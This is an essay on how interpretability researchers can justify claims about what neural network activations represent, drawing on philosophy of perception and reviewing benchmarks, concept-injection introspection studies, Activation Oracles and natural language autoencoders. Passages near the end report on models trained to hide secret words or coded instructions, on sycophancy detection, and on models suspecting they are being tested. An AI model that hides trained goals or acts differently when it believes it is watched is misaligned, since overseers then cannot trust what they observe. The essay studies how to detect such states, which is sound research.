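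*The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright, 2007) describes a conservative view on which perceptual warrant, like other empirical warrant, depends on a background theory. For perception, this theory is "minimally controversial, maximally general", and one defense of relying on it is that people have a rational warrant to accept it without evidence. Interpretability researchers' bridging claims are neither general nor uncontroversial, so this defense does not readily extend to them. For example, there is evidence against the claim that a latent with an accurate description probably corresponds to something the network learned.

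If the inferentialists or conservatives are right, perception needs bridging claims too. Perceptual claims would still be better supported than claims about unit 12, because since infancy people have been testing whether they can trust their eyes.

### Five differences between readouts and experiences

#### Presenting something as being so

An experience of a cup presents the cup as being there, but a readout of 3.7 does not present anything as being the case. Displaying the values as a graph or coloured grid doesn't help, because the researcher's experience then presents a line or coloured squares. An AI system trained to describe activations does produce claims about them, but anyone who relies on those claims needs a reason to trust the system.

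Because of this difference, readouts cannot be treated as experiences on Pryor's or McDowell's account, since both hold that an experience justifies a belief because of what it presents. The difference also matters for Burge, whose account begins with a state that represents something to the perceiver. It need not matter on a simpler reliability theory, because a reading can be a reliable sign of something without presenting it. It matters less for Huemer, who requires only that the encoding claim seem true to the researcher.

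#### A record of guiding successful action

People use their eyes to catch balls and cross roads, and would soon notice if vision regularly misled them. Readouts do not seem to have a comparable record of successful use. This difference matters most for Burge and for those who appeal to biological function, because such a record could explain why perception is reliable. Pryor does not need one, since he believes experiences would justify perceptual beliefs however unreliable they were.

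Unit 12 may have a record of success. Training adjusted the weights until the classifier labelled pictures well, so if later layers depend on the unit, its values have been guiding successful behaviour. But the network, not the researcher, used those values successfully. In perception, the same history supports both the perceptual state and the beliefs the perceiver forms from it. Training a classifier, by contrast, does not make a researcher good at telling what its units stand for.

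Interpretability is a young field, but a researcher's method of interpretation could acquire a track record, as perception has, if someone could independently check whether its results were right. This difference between interpretation and perception is therefore not necessarily permanent.

#### Checking by another sense

A person who sees a cup but doubts that it is really there can check by touching it, but a researcher cannot use another sense to check whether unit 12 represents a curve.

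This seems a weak objection to readouts. Nobody can hear or feel that a tomato is red, but people can have perceptual justification for believing it. None of the accounts by Pryor, McDowell and Burge requires a second sense for every belief. The difference matters more if Kriegel is right, because agreement between the senses is a good reason to believe that experiences indicate the truth.

Researchers can check one method against another, somewhat as a person can check sight by touch, because they can inspect weights and intervene as well as record activations. But not every pair of methods provides an independent check. A probe and a sparse autoencoder often start from the same activations, whereas sight and touch detect a cup separately, through light and pressure.

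#### What a state stands for

Pryor says that perceptually basic propositions concern the observable properties of objects. A cup's roundness is one such property, but what unit 12 stands for is not observable in its value, weights or connections. What it stands for may also depend on how the network was trained and on what later layers do with the value.

Yet people sometimes seem to see what things stand for. An experienced driver sees that a sign means "stop" without having to work it out. Pryor would probably treat this like the policeman case, in which a person sees something simpler and relies on background knowledge. McDowell could allow the meaning to be part of the experience, since he thinks learned concepts shape what people see.

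Even on the more generous account, the driver can see what the sign means because a convention fixes the meaning of such signs and other people have taught it to the driver. No convention determines what unit 12 stands for, and nobody can look up the answer. A researcher could learn to see units as curve detectors as easily as drivers learn to see what signs mean, and still be wrong. This difference therefore matters on all three accounts, and it is the hardest of the five to remove.

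#### The researcher's choices

People choose where to look, but not how their visual system breaks up a scene. A researcher studying a neural network chooses the layer, the images and the basis, which is the set of directions along which to read the activations. For example, one researcher may record single units while another records an autoencoder's latents.

On McDowell's account, the researcher's choices matter because perceivers don't decide what their experience presents to them. If a pattern appears only because of those choices, the network has not imposed it as a scene imposes itself on an observer. On Burge's account, a method that is reliable with one collection of images may not be reliable with another. Pryor would count the choices as a problem only when the researcher has evidence that they produced the pattern. The study of BERT provided such evidence by showing that a neuron's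 apparent meaning changed with the collection of sentences.

But scientists who use microscopes also choose how thinly to slice a specimen, which dye to apply and what kind of radiation to use. They can still learn what is in the specimen, especially if a structure shows up under several techniques.

### The advantages of readouts

Readouts are in some ways better evidence than experiences. A witness may remember a car badly after one look in poor light, but a researcher can run the same photograph through the classifier repeatedly, get the same values, and record every unit in every layer. The researcher can also set any unit to any value and observe the effect, which nobody can do to a living brain.

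*Experience generalized* argues that the authority of experience has always come from an unbroken physical connection between the observer and the thing observed, rather than from the human sense organs. Instruments can now provide that connection without them, so on this view there is no reason to rank a readout below an observation. The calculation that leads from the pixels of a photograph to the value 3.7 has no gaps, and a researcher can inspect every step.

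This is a good reply to anyone who distrusts readouts only because they come from a machine. But the connection runs from the photograph to the unit, so it best supports a claim about the photograph's effect on the unit. The photograph of the wheel contains both the curve and the plain background, and an unbroken connection to both does not show which of them the unit represents.

### Hacking on seeing with a microscope

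The ability to alter the network may be a more important advantage. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book on scientific realism, Hacking argues that people learn to see with a microscope by doing things, not just by looking. A beginner cannot tell a speck of dust from a fruit fly's salivary gland until they have dissected a fly under the lens. A biologist who injects fluid into part of a cell and watches the needle go through the cell wall becomes more confident that the part is really there.

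Hacking is replying to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, who denied that people see through microscopes. Van Fraassen argued that we could in principle travel to Jupiter and look at its moons without a telescope, but cannot shrink ourselves to look at a microscopic creature. Hacking answers with the example of a metal grid, which starts as a large drawing with a letter in each square. A manufacturer reduces the drawing photographically until it is barely visible. With any of a dozen kinds of microscope, people can see the original letters on the tiny metal disc. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that it is a grid.

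Biologists used such grids to study dense bodies, small dots seen in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The dots might have been artefacts of the microscope or of the way the specimen was prepared. So the biologists mounted slices of platelet on a grid, photographed them with an electron microscope, then stained them and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same places. Hacking's colleague Richard Skaer had expected to show that they were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

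Hacking makes what he calls an argument from coincidence. If two instruments depend on almost entirely unrelated physical processes, it would be an absurd coincidence for both to produce the same false pattern. The argument needs little theory about how the instruments work. For example, scientists kept trusting the images from one kind of microscope after learning that diffraction produced them, though they had first thought the images were shadows of molecules.

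His argument applies well to some questions in interpretability. When two autoencoders learn different latents from the same activations, the latents fail his test, and a researcher should suspect that they are partly artefacts of the method. A structure that appears with several unrelated methods is much more likely to belong to the network.

However, an encoding claim goes beyond the claim that a structure is real. Hacking points out that nobody could tell from the pictures what the dense bodies were, and that biochemists would have to find out. He also gives the example of an electron micrograph that *Life* magazine printed in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene. The biologist Gunther Stent later said that this title made no sense, because nobody at the time understood well enough what a gene was. Similarly, independent methods could show that unit 12 reliably does something distinctive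 without showing what it represents.

Interventions help close this gap because they provide evidence that the network uses the unit. But a biologist can watch a needle enter a cell, whereas a researcher who changes unit 12 sees only other numbers change and has to decide whether that change has anything to do with curves.

### The microscope analogy in interpretability

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, compare interpretability to early microscopy. They suggest that visualisations of neural networks may be revealing a new world, as Robert Hooke's drawings did when he discovered cells. They also take a warning from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two have survived, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues present their own three claims about networks as similarly speculative.

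Hacking's history of the microscope makes the comparison less encouraging. Microscopes improved little for a long time after Hooke's, and scientists discovered few important facts with them before about 1860. The anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow a microscope in his laboratory in 1800, and Hacking thinks this was sensible, because what people saw through it was mostly the defects of its lenses. Interpretability researchers have exact readouts, but the methods they use to process those readouts further may introduce similar distortions.

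The evidence in *Zoom In* is much stronger than a table of six photographs. Olah and colleagues studied units in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit prefers a particular orientation. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves:

- Images optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible contain curves.
- The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation.
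- It responds as expected to artificial curves on various backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a picture rotates, the unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
- Its incoming weights can be read as a procedure for detecting curves.
- Later units that respond to circles, spirals and other curved shapes make use of it.
- Weights that the researchers set by hand, following the same procedure, largely reproduce its behaviour.

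Together these arguments come close to meeting Hacking's standard. The artificial pictures would quickly reveal a unit that responded to single objects on plain backgrounds. The weights are also a different source of evidence from the activations, and the later units provide evidence of use.

However, these arguments are less independent of each other than an electron beam and a fluorescent dye are. The first four all rely on the same unit's responses to different pictures. Olah and colleagues' reading of the incoming weights as a procedure for detecting curves depends on their description of the earlier units as line detectors and simpler curve detectors. The argument about later units likewise depends on what those units detect.

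*Curve Circuits* (2021) develops the last of the seven arguments. Its artificial neurons respond to artificial curves in roughly the same way as the natural neurons, across a range of sizes and orientations. They resemble Hacking's grid in that people made them and so know how they work. But unlike the grid, which tests a microscope, they test an idea about how the natural neurons detect curves. Their success shows that the proposed procedure is enough to produce similar responses to curves.

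Olah and colleagues carefully conclude that curves cause the units to fire, that different units respond to different orientations, and that any other causes are rare or have weaker effects. The evidence supports these claims well, but they are claims about what the units respond to. The claim that the units represent curves also needs the evidence about how the network uses these units, and an account of what would count as an error.

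### A tumour and a curve detector

Experts often seem to see things that other people have to work out. A radiologist, for example, may glance at a chest X-ray and see a tumour. A judgement can be instant and still rely on background knowledge, as when Pryor's driver concludes that the tank is empty. The radiologist certainly sees a pale patch with an uneven edge, but her justification for thinking it is a tumour may depend on what she knows about such patches.

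Pryor allows that training can change what an experience represents. He suggests that a person might come to visually experience a painting as expressionist. If something similar has happened to the radiologist, her belief that there is a tumour could be perceptually basic. Pryor takes no position on how far training can change experience, and he thinks it is very difficult to separate the content of an experience from the beliefs it leads to. On his account, then, the radiologist herself may be unable to tell whether she has immediate justification.

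Hacking's account gives a clearer answer about the mass. X-rays passed through it and left its outline on the film, so the film is a map of how the radiation interacted with the body. If the map is good, she sees the mass with the machine. A laboratory may need to determine whether the mass is malignant, just as biochemists needed to determine what the dense bodies were.

Burge's account also supports her judgements, provided that they are reliable. During her training, she could compare what she saw on the films with the results of biopsies and operations. That would explain why she is reliable, even if she cannot say what distinguishes a tumour from a harmless patch.

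A researcher might look at the nine photographs that most activate a unit and immediately see that it detects curves. She perceives the photographs, and probably that they all contain a similar curve, but she does not perceive the unit or its connections.

She could reply that the sheet of photographs is also a map, because the unit's values determined which pictures appear on it, much as the mass determined the pattern on the X-ray film. This seems right, and she may see with the sheet what the unit responds to most strongly. But the sheet leaves out everything that activates the unit less. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle feature common to these. If the top nine photographs for such a unit all showed cats, a researcher might see a "cat detector" just as immediately.

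A researcher who concludes from a unit's top images that it encodes curves is making an inference, even if the thought comes to her without effort. The inference may be good, especially if she knows of other units with similar top images that passed stricter tests.

Experience with many units might turn this inference into expert judgement. Olah and colleagues say that thousands of hours of studying neurons convinced them that most neurons, or other directions in activation space, are understandable. But practice makes people more confident as well as more accurate, and they can tell the two apart only by having their mistakes corrected. A biopsy can show the radiologist that she was wrong. Researchers can test their readings of a neuron with artificial images and interventions, but the results must themselves be interpreted before they can reveal a mistake.

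On Huemer's principle, a researcher has some justification for believing that a unit detects curves simply because it seems to her that it does. A colleague who looks at the same photographs and thinks the unit detects single objects would also have some justification. Both would lose at least part of their justification if they learned that annotators found patterns for random directions in BERT about as often as for its neurons. In Pryor's terms, this evidence explains away how things seem. But the annotators were reading sentences, so their results count against the researcher's impression only to the extent that people find patterns in photographs just as readily.

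### Whether expectation can corrupt seeing

Bichat distrusted the microscope partly because, in obscure conditions, "each sees in his own way and according as he is affected". Likewise, a researcher who expects a unit to detect curves may find curves in the images that activate it most more easily than someone with no expectations.

Philosophers disagree about what such an effect does to justification. Pryor mentions evidence that people who believe they are looking at a carrot see it as more orange than they otherwise would. He doesn't think this weakens their justification for believing it is orange. Sunglasses also change how things look, but nobody thinks they justify the wearer's beliefs. He accepts that two people with different background beliefs could have different experiences of the same thing and both be justified in believing what they see.

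Susanna Siegel argues against this in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017). In her main example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and the fear makes his neutral face look angry to her. If she then takes his expression as further evidence that he is angry, she is using her original suspicion to support itself. Siegel holds that an experience can be irrational because of how it came about, and that such an experience gives less support to a belief, even if the person cannot tell that anything is wrong.

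If Siegel is right, a researcher's expectations could weaken her evidence before she draws any conclusion from it. If she already believes that unit 12 detects curves, the octagonal tile might look slightly rounded to her. Pryor would say that she still has prima facie justification for believing that the tile is rounded, although measuring it with a ruler could defeat that justification.

When the photographs are clear, the researcher's expectations probably affect how she interprets them more than how they look to her. She has to decide which of many shared properties to name, and whether to dismiss the tile as an exception. Pryor's defence of the carrot doesn't apply to these decisions, because he was defending the step from an experience to a belief in what it presents, and they come after that step. On either philosopher's view, someone who already believes in curve detectors and counts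 every doubtful picture as evidence for them is reasoning badly.

Researchers can reduce this risk by having people judge the images without knowing which unit they came from or what anyone expects to find. The annotators in the BERT study also judged their examples blind, but they still found patterns that provide little information about a particular neuron.

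## Reliability and calibration as a foundation

Blind judging is worthwhile because it makes people's judgements more likely to be correct. In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory of justification based on this kind of reliability. Under the theory, called reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process and can't defend it.

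If Goldman is right, a researcher whose labelling method is usually right about units is justified in believing its labels without first defending a bridging claim. But many philosophers doubt that reliability is enough for justification, and a method's reliability is hard to measure when nobody can look up the correct labels.

### Goldman's theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliabilism as a form of foundationalism. Some processes, such as vision, start from something other than beliefs. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified and can serve as foundations. Other processes, such as inference, start from beliefs. Goldman calls these processes conditionally reliable if their conclusions are usually true when the starting beliefs are true. The conclusions of a conditionally reliable process are justified if the starting beliefs are justified.

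A researcher who labels unit 12 starts from activation reports and beliefs about photographs, so the claim about what the unit encodes is not a foundation. Those starting beliefs are easy to justify, and once they are justified, the claim is too if the method usually produces true labels from true reports. Goldman therefore accepts the first clause of Fumerton's principle and rejects the second.

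He adds that the person must not have a defeater, such as a good reason to distrust the process. For example, someone who has read the study of BERT but names a neuron based on a single collection of sentences has a reason to doubt the name.

### The clairvoyant and the inherited script

BonJour's best-known objection to this kind of theory is the case of Norman, a highly reliable clairvoyant who doesn't know that he is one. His clairvoyance makes him believe that the President is in New York, but he has no evidence for or against this belief or the reliability of whatever produced it. Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp has very accurate beliefs about the temperature because of a chip in his head that he doesn't know about. Both men form their beliefs through reliable processes, but to most people the beliefs seem unjustified.

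Sellars had already set a stricter standard in 1956. He held that the report "This is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker knows that such reports are a reliable sign of green things. This seems to start another regress, because people learn that their reports are reliable by making observations. Sellars replied that a person can now remember earlier reports and count them as evidence, even though they were not knowledge when the person made them.

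These philosophers were writing about people and their senses, but a researcher could easily end up in Norman's position. Suppose she inherits a script from a colleague who has left. It takes in activations and prints a label, which for unit 12 is "curves". The script happens to be right 95% of the time, but nobody has tested it and she has never wondered whether it is reliable. On Goldman's original theory, she is justified in believing the label. BonJour would say she is no more justified than Norman. Sellars would say she doesn't know what unit 12 encodes until she knows the script is reliable.

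Goldman later argued that people in Norman's position do have defeaters. His argument is more convincing when applied to the researcher, since anyone who works in interpretability has heard of plausible labels that turned out to be wrong. But critics answer that the examples can be changed to remove the defeaters. Alston proposed that the belief must rest on an experience, or some other state the person has access to, that is in fact a reliable sign of the belief's truth. One objection is that an unexplained itch could be a reliable sign of where the President is without helping someone who did not know it was. The same objection applies to the printed label, which could be reliable without helping a researcher who did not know it was.

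Jack Lyons limits foundational beliefs to those that come from a perceptual system. He thinks a member of an alien species with evolved organs of clairvoyance could be justified in believing what Norman believes. The script is more like Truetemp's chip than like such an organ. It is even more like another of Lyons's examples, in which neuroscientists implant a device that responds to a person's perceptual beliefs by making the person believe a randomly chosen, complicated theorem of logic. The theorems are all true, so the process is perfectly reliable, but the person's beliefs in them seem unjustified because the perceptual beliefs are not evidence for the theorems.

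Sellars's demand seems too strict for perception, since it may imply that infants and animals know nothing by looking. This objection doesn't apply to researchers, because they can test their scripts. A researcher who knows her method is reliable would also satisfy both Goldman and his critics.

To measure reliability, she has to decide what counts as the same process. Philosophers call this the generality problem. The script might be right 95% of the time overall, but 99% in early layers and 60% in late ones. Its label for unit 12 belongs both to the full set of labels and to the set for early or late layers, and Goldman's theory doesn't determine which accuracy figure to use.

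### Networks built around an answer

Calibrating a method requires cases where researchers know the correct answer without using that method. An ordinary network has no labels showing which of its parts represent curves, so researchers have built networks whose representations they chose in advance.

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the type of network used in most language models. One example program calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Tracr sets the network's weights without training and gives each program variable its own place in the activations, so the user knows where the network stores the fraction and which later step uses it.

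This planted answer is about as free of interpretation as an encoding claim can be. It meets all three of Harding's conditions by design, including the one that caused the most trouble for unit 12, because the program specifies the correct value and so what counts as an error. But that standard comes from a programmer's intentions, and nobody intended a unit in an ordinary network to do anything in particular. Compiled networks are also much tidier than trained ones, which probably pack many features into the same dimensions. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of their networks to study this packing, but a method that finds every variable in a compiled network could still fail on a trained one.

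InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses trained networks instead. During training, the researchers swapped activations between two runs and penalised the network if its output didn't change as a chosen circuit's output would. They also penalised it if parts outside the circuit affected the output. Networks trained to match Tracr's circuits kept those circuits while looking more realistic. The team then used InterpBench to compare methods of finding circuits.

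The answer here depends on slightly more interpretation. The researchers know which circuit they rewarded, but their evidence that the network learned it comes from swaps of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues found that two incompatible algorithms could both pass such a test perfectly in one small network. Penalising the parts outside the circuit rules out some rival explanations but does not show that only one remains.

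The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, covers four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. One part tests methods for finding the components that matter for a task, and the other tests methods for locating a variable, such as whether an addition requires carrying a one. A method trained on examples of the variable was best at locating it, while sparse autoencoder latents did no better than single neurons.

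Most of MIB's models are ordinary, so its results are more likely to transfer. But people proposed its variables rather than planting them in the networks, and the benchmark scores a location by whether swapping activations there changes the output as the proposed variable predicts. A high score therefore shows that a method does well in this kind of experiment, and someone who doubts the bridging claim behind the experiment will also doubt the score. Across these three projects, the networks with clearer planted answers are less like the ones researchers want to understand.

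*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) calibrates estimates of how much each component of a network affects an output, which are more modest than claims about what the network encodes. The method tests these estimates on interventions that were not used to make them. In one experiment, a gradient-based estimate that took little compute accounted for 82% of the variation in the effects of these new interventions. Multiplying all the estimates by a single correction factor raised this to 96%.

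One can check such a prediction without interpreting any unit, and the test can use the network of interest itself. But the test doesn't show what the components represent. The method also takes as given which components or directions to measure, a choice that Erramilli treats as a hypothesis.

### Error rates and rare features

Even if a method makes mistakes at the same rates in planted and ordinary networks, its labels may be much less reliable in the ordinary ones. Suppose a method gives the label "curves" to 90% of the units that encode curves and to 10% of the others. The table shows the result in two networks of 1,000 units.

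| | Benchmark network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Units that encode curves | 500 | 10 |
| Correct "curves" labels | 450 | 9 |
| Incorrect "curves" labels | 50 | 99 |
| Share of "curves" labels that are correct | 90% | 8% |

Goldman's theory concerns the last row, because a process's reliability depends on what proportion of the beliefs it produces are true. A benchmark can supply the error rates, but not how common curve units are in an ordinary network. A researcher needs a rough estimate of that to calculate the proportion, and the estimate is itself a claim about what many units encode.

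### Injected concepts

Researchers can also plant an answer in an ordinary model while it is running. Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) to test whether models can accurately report on their own activations. In the main experiment, he:

1. recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about {word}", using 50 randomly selected words;
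2. subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector for each word;
3. added this vector to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about;
4. had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the answers.

To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought and identify the concept, and it had to notice the injection before it mentioned the word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection, though that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The vectors did not make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions to which it normally answered no, so a general tendency to agree does not explain its reports.

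The researcher knows exactly which numbers were put into the model, but the statement that the vector represents "bread" is an encoding claim. Lindsey supports it by noting that adding the vector at sufficient strength makes the model's responses reflect the word. This is good evidence that the vector affects output, but it is also another bridging claim. Méloux and Sutter's results, along with Harding's worry about disturbing other properties, give some reason to be careful about such claims.

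Other vectors show how much the test depends on this step. Lindsey injected random vectors at a high strength, and the model noticed 9 out of 100. It also noticed reversed concept vectors about as well as ordinary ones. But nobody knew what the random or reversed vectors meant, so nobody could score the words the model said it had noticed, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspected the model had made them up.

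Noticing an injection and naming it seem to be different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models could tell something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". "Apple" was also among the most frequent answers when one of Lindsey's models falsely claimed to detect an injected thought. Only naming could support an encoding claim, and naming is the less reliable ability.

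Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that models detect injected vectors at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across a variety of prompts. They attribute this ability largely to post-training, so a score for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The experiments also do not establish how well a model reports states that arise on their own, which may be weaker than an injected vector and spread over several layers.

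### Descriptions in words

According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), earlier tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves", so researchers have to interpret their output. Some newer tools produce sentences, such as "the model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'". Unlike a readout, such a sentence is propositional and can serve as a premise, but by BonJour's dilemma it also needs justification.

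Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried an early version of this idea in 2023. They gave GPT-4 passages of text that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, and asked it to describe the neuron. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 of about 307,000 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

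Jing Huang and colleagues tested the most confident of these descriptions later that year. They checked whether each neuron was active on the inputs its description covered and inactive on others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the covered inputs. The descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions suggested. Scores of this sort are also high for some networks with random weights, so they were a poor guide to which of GPT-4's hypotheses were right.

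#### Activation Oracles

Bills and colleagues' method describes a neuron using many inputs that activate it. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about the activations from a single input. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target. Its prompt contains a plain-language question and some placeholders. The researchers add the target's activations at the placeholders' positions, just after the oracle's second layer.

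The training data contained about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle learned to answer questions about instructions the target had received, to answer yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether its sentiment was positive), and to predict the words just before or after the text from which the activations came. In each case, the researchers took the right answer from the text and assumed that it could be recovered from the activations.

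Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on target models with planted secrets. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 versions of a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, the target followed a coded instruction that it had learned to keep secret, and the oracle scored 59% against 52%. For each test, they tried two questions on separate validation prompts and used the better one.

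This is a good kind of planted answer, because people know which word they trained a model to hint at without interpreting any activations. They don't know whether the particular activations they gave the oracle encode that word, so a wrong answer is harder to interpret than a correct one. A correct answer is strong evidence, because the oracle had never been trained on activations from a model with a secret and was unlikely to produce "moon" by chance.

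The oracle can't give a reason for its answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it often guesses wrong, wasn't trained to express uncertainty, and answers even when its confidence is low. They also describe their tests as simplified and narrow.

#### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

A method that verbalizes activations might correctly describe the text that produced them but tell researchers nothing else about the target model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two earlier methods for this problem. One trained a model to answer questions about activations, much like an oracle. The other, Patchscopes, inserted an activation into a model with no special training. The paper compared both with a model of the same type that was given only the original text and the question, which asked for a fact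 such as a country's currency.

| Method | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader of activations | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

A model that never saw the activations did at least as well, on average, as either method. So good scores on these questions do not show that a reader extracts anything from the activations beyond what is in the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction were about as accurate as the trained reader's on most of the tasks, so readers could also be reconstructing the text and answering from it.

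They then taught the target facts that the reader had not learned, about invented people and their favourite foods, drinks and sports. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question. In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the facts and the target had not. A reader that described only what the target had learned should have got every answer wrong, but the trained reader was right between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been correct by chance, since there were few possible answers. The rest presumably came from what the reader itself had learned.

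Karvonen and colleagues later repeated a version of the test, randomly assigning real foods and sports to invented people. Their oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The input gave only the person's name, so some of the information must have come from the target's activations. Li and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't apply to every reader or question, but it does mean that researchers can't rely on a description of a model's knowledge until a test has ruled out the text and the reader's own knowledge as its source.

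#### Oracles in 2026

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training data to discourage oracles from giving answers they could infer from the text alone. Another model split a target model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer it from the activations on the first part. With this and other changes, oracles gave more specific answers and invented fewer details, though they still invented details often.

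Their results also show that measured reliability depends heavily on what counts as the process. When they asked an oracle whether a target was being sycophantic, the original version was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to say "No" to everything. But its internal preference for "Yes" over "No" was stronger for a sycophantic case than for an honest one 83% of the time. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94% of the agreed answers were right, but only about a fifth of the cases remained.

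A reliabilist can accept any of these figures but needs to know which one applies. The researcher can settle this by deciding in advance to accept only answers that pass the filter. But the 94% comes from a game in which the answer is a single word, and ten answers from the same oracle can agree because they share a mistake. The filter therefore needs testing again before anyone relies on it for a question such as what the target believes.

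#### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from answers that researchers supply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for such answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two models together. The first turns an activation into a written explanation, and the second tries to recover the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards accurate recovery. After training, the recovered activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

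Testing explanations by recovery requires no human labels, but a false explanation can pass the test. The two models could in principle develop a private code, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French did little harm to recovery. They also found that the explanations contained false statements about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records incorrectly described the passage as mentioning a particular chronicle.

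Statements about a text's theme were true more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement also tended to harm recovery more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. These patterns are sensible guides to which explanations to trust, but the team could establish them only for statements about the text, which people can check. Applying them to statements about what a model is thinking assumes that mistakes in those statements follow the same pattern.

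One such statement is that a model suspects it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect it. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test more often in safety and capability tests than in ordinary use. They mentioned one less often when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic, though some differences were within the noise. Adding a vector for test awareness raised the rate of these mentions, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

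The team concludes that the method can detect awareness that a model does not express, but warns that a rate of 20% does not mean the model is 20% sure. The evidence is reasonable but has a gap. A reader that recovered only the style of the prompt would also respond to realistic rewriting, and the injected vector counts as "awareness of testing" only if another encoding claim is true.

### What justifies a description

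An explanation's fluency is no reason to trust it, since fluent explanations are no more likely to be true than clumsy ones. Some studies report that models explain their own activations better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this advantage follows from the architecture, since a model already works in its own format and another model needs a translation. On this account, the advantage gives a model no special authority about its own activations, because a description can be in the right format and still be false.

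People often accept what others tell them without checking, and some philosophers think they are entitled to do so until they have a reason for doubt. Researchers already have reasons to doubt language models, which regularly produce false statements about texts that anyone can read. A language model's description of a representation therefore needs support from another source.

One source of support is a record of success on planted answers similar to the current case, such as the secret words. Another is a prediction about something other than activations. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker early on. The researchers guessed that its training data might pair translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such data. Inspecting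 that data doesn't require trusting the autoencoder, so it supports the explanation well, although the prediction was about the behaviour's origin, not the exact content of any activation.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that calibration cannot settle what an instrument detects when scientists are looking for something new. His main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that his metal bars had picked up gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They couldn't tell whether their detectors were good without knowing whether there were waves of that strength to detect, and they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. He thought that scientists escape it through social processes, such as judging one another's competence, because the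 evidence can't force a conclusion.

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into them. Their analysis method picked up these pulses much better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, and that his method might be better at finding them. Collins argues that a test signal calibrates an instrument only if it resembles the unknown signal closely enough, and this was part of the dispute.

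An injected concept vector is a test signal in the same sense. A model that recognises the injected vector for "bread" may not recognise its own state when it thinks of bread without the injection. The same problem applies to planted secrets and compiled programs, since each stands in for something in an ordinary network that researchers can't check directly.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied to Collins in 1994. He agreed that calibration was not decisive in Weber's case, but denied that only social pressure was left to settle the dispute. The critics had also analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method and still found nothing. A programming error had produced some of Weber's results. Weber had also reported that his detector and another laboratory's responded at the same moments, but he had mixed up the time zones, and the recordings were more than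 four hours apart. Franklin thought these reasons together made it rational to reject Weber's claim.

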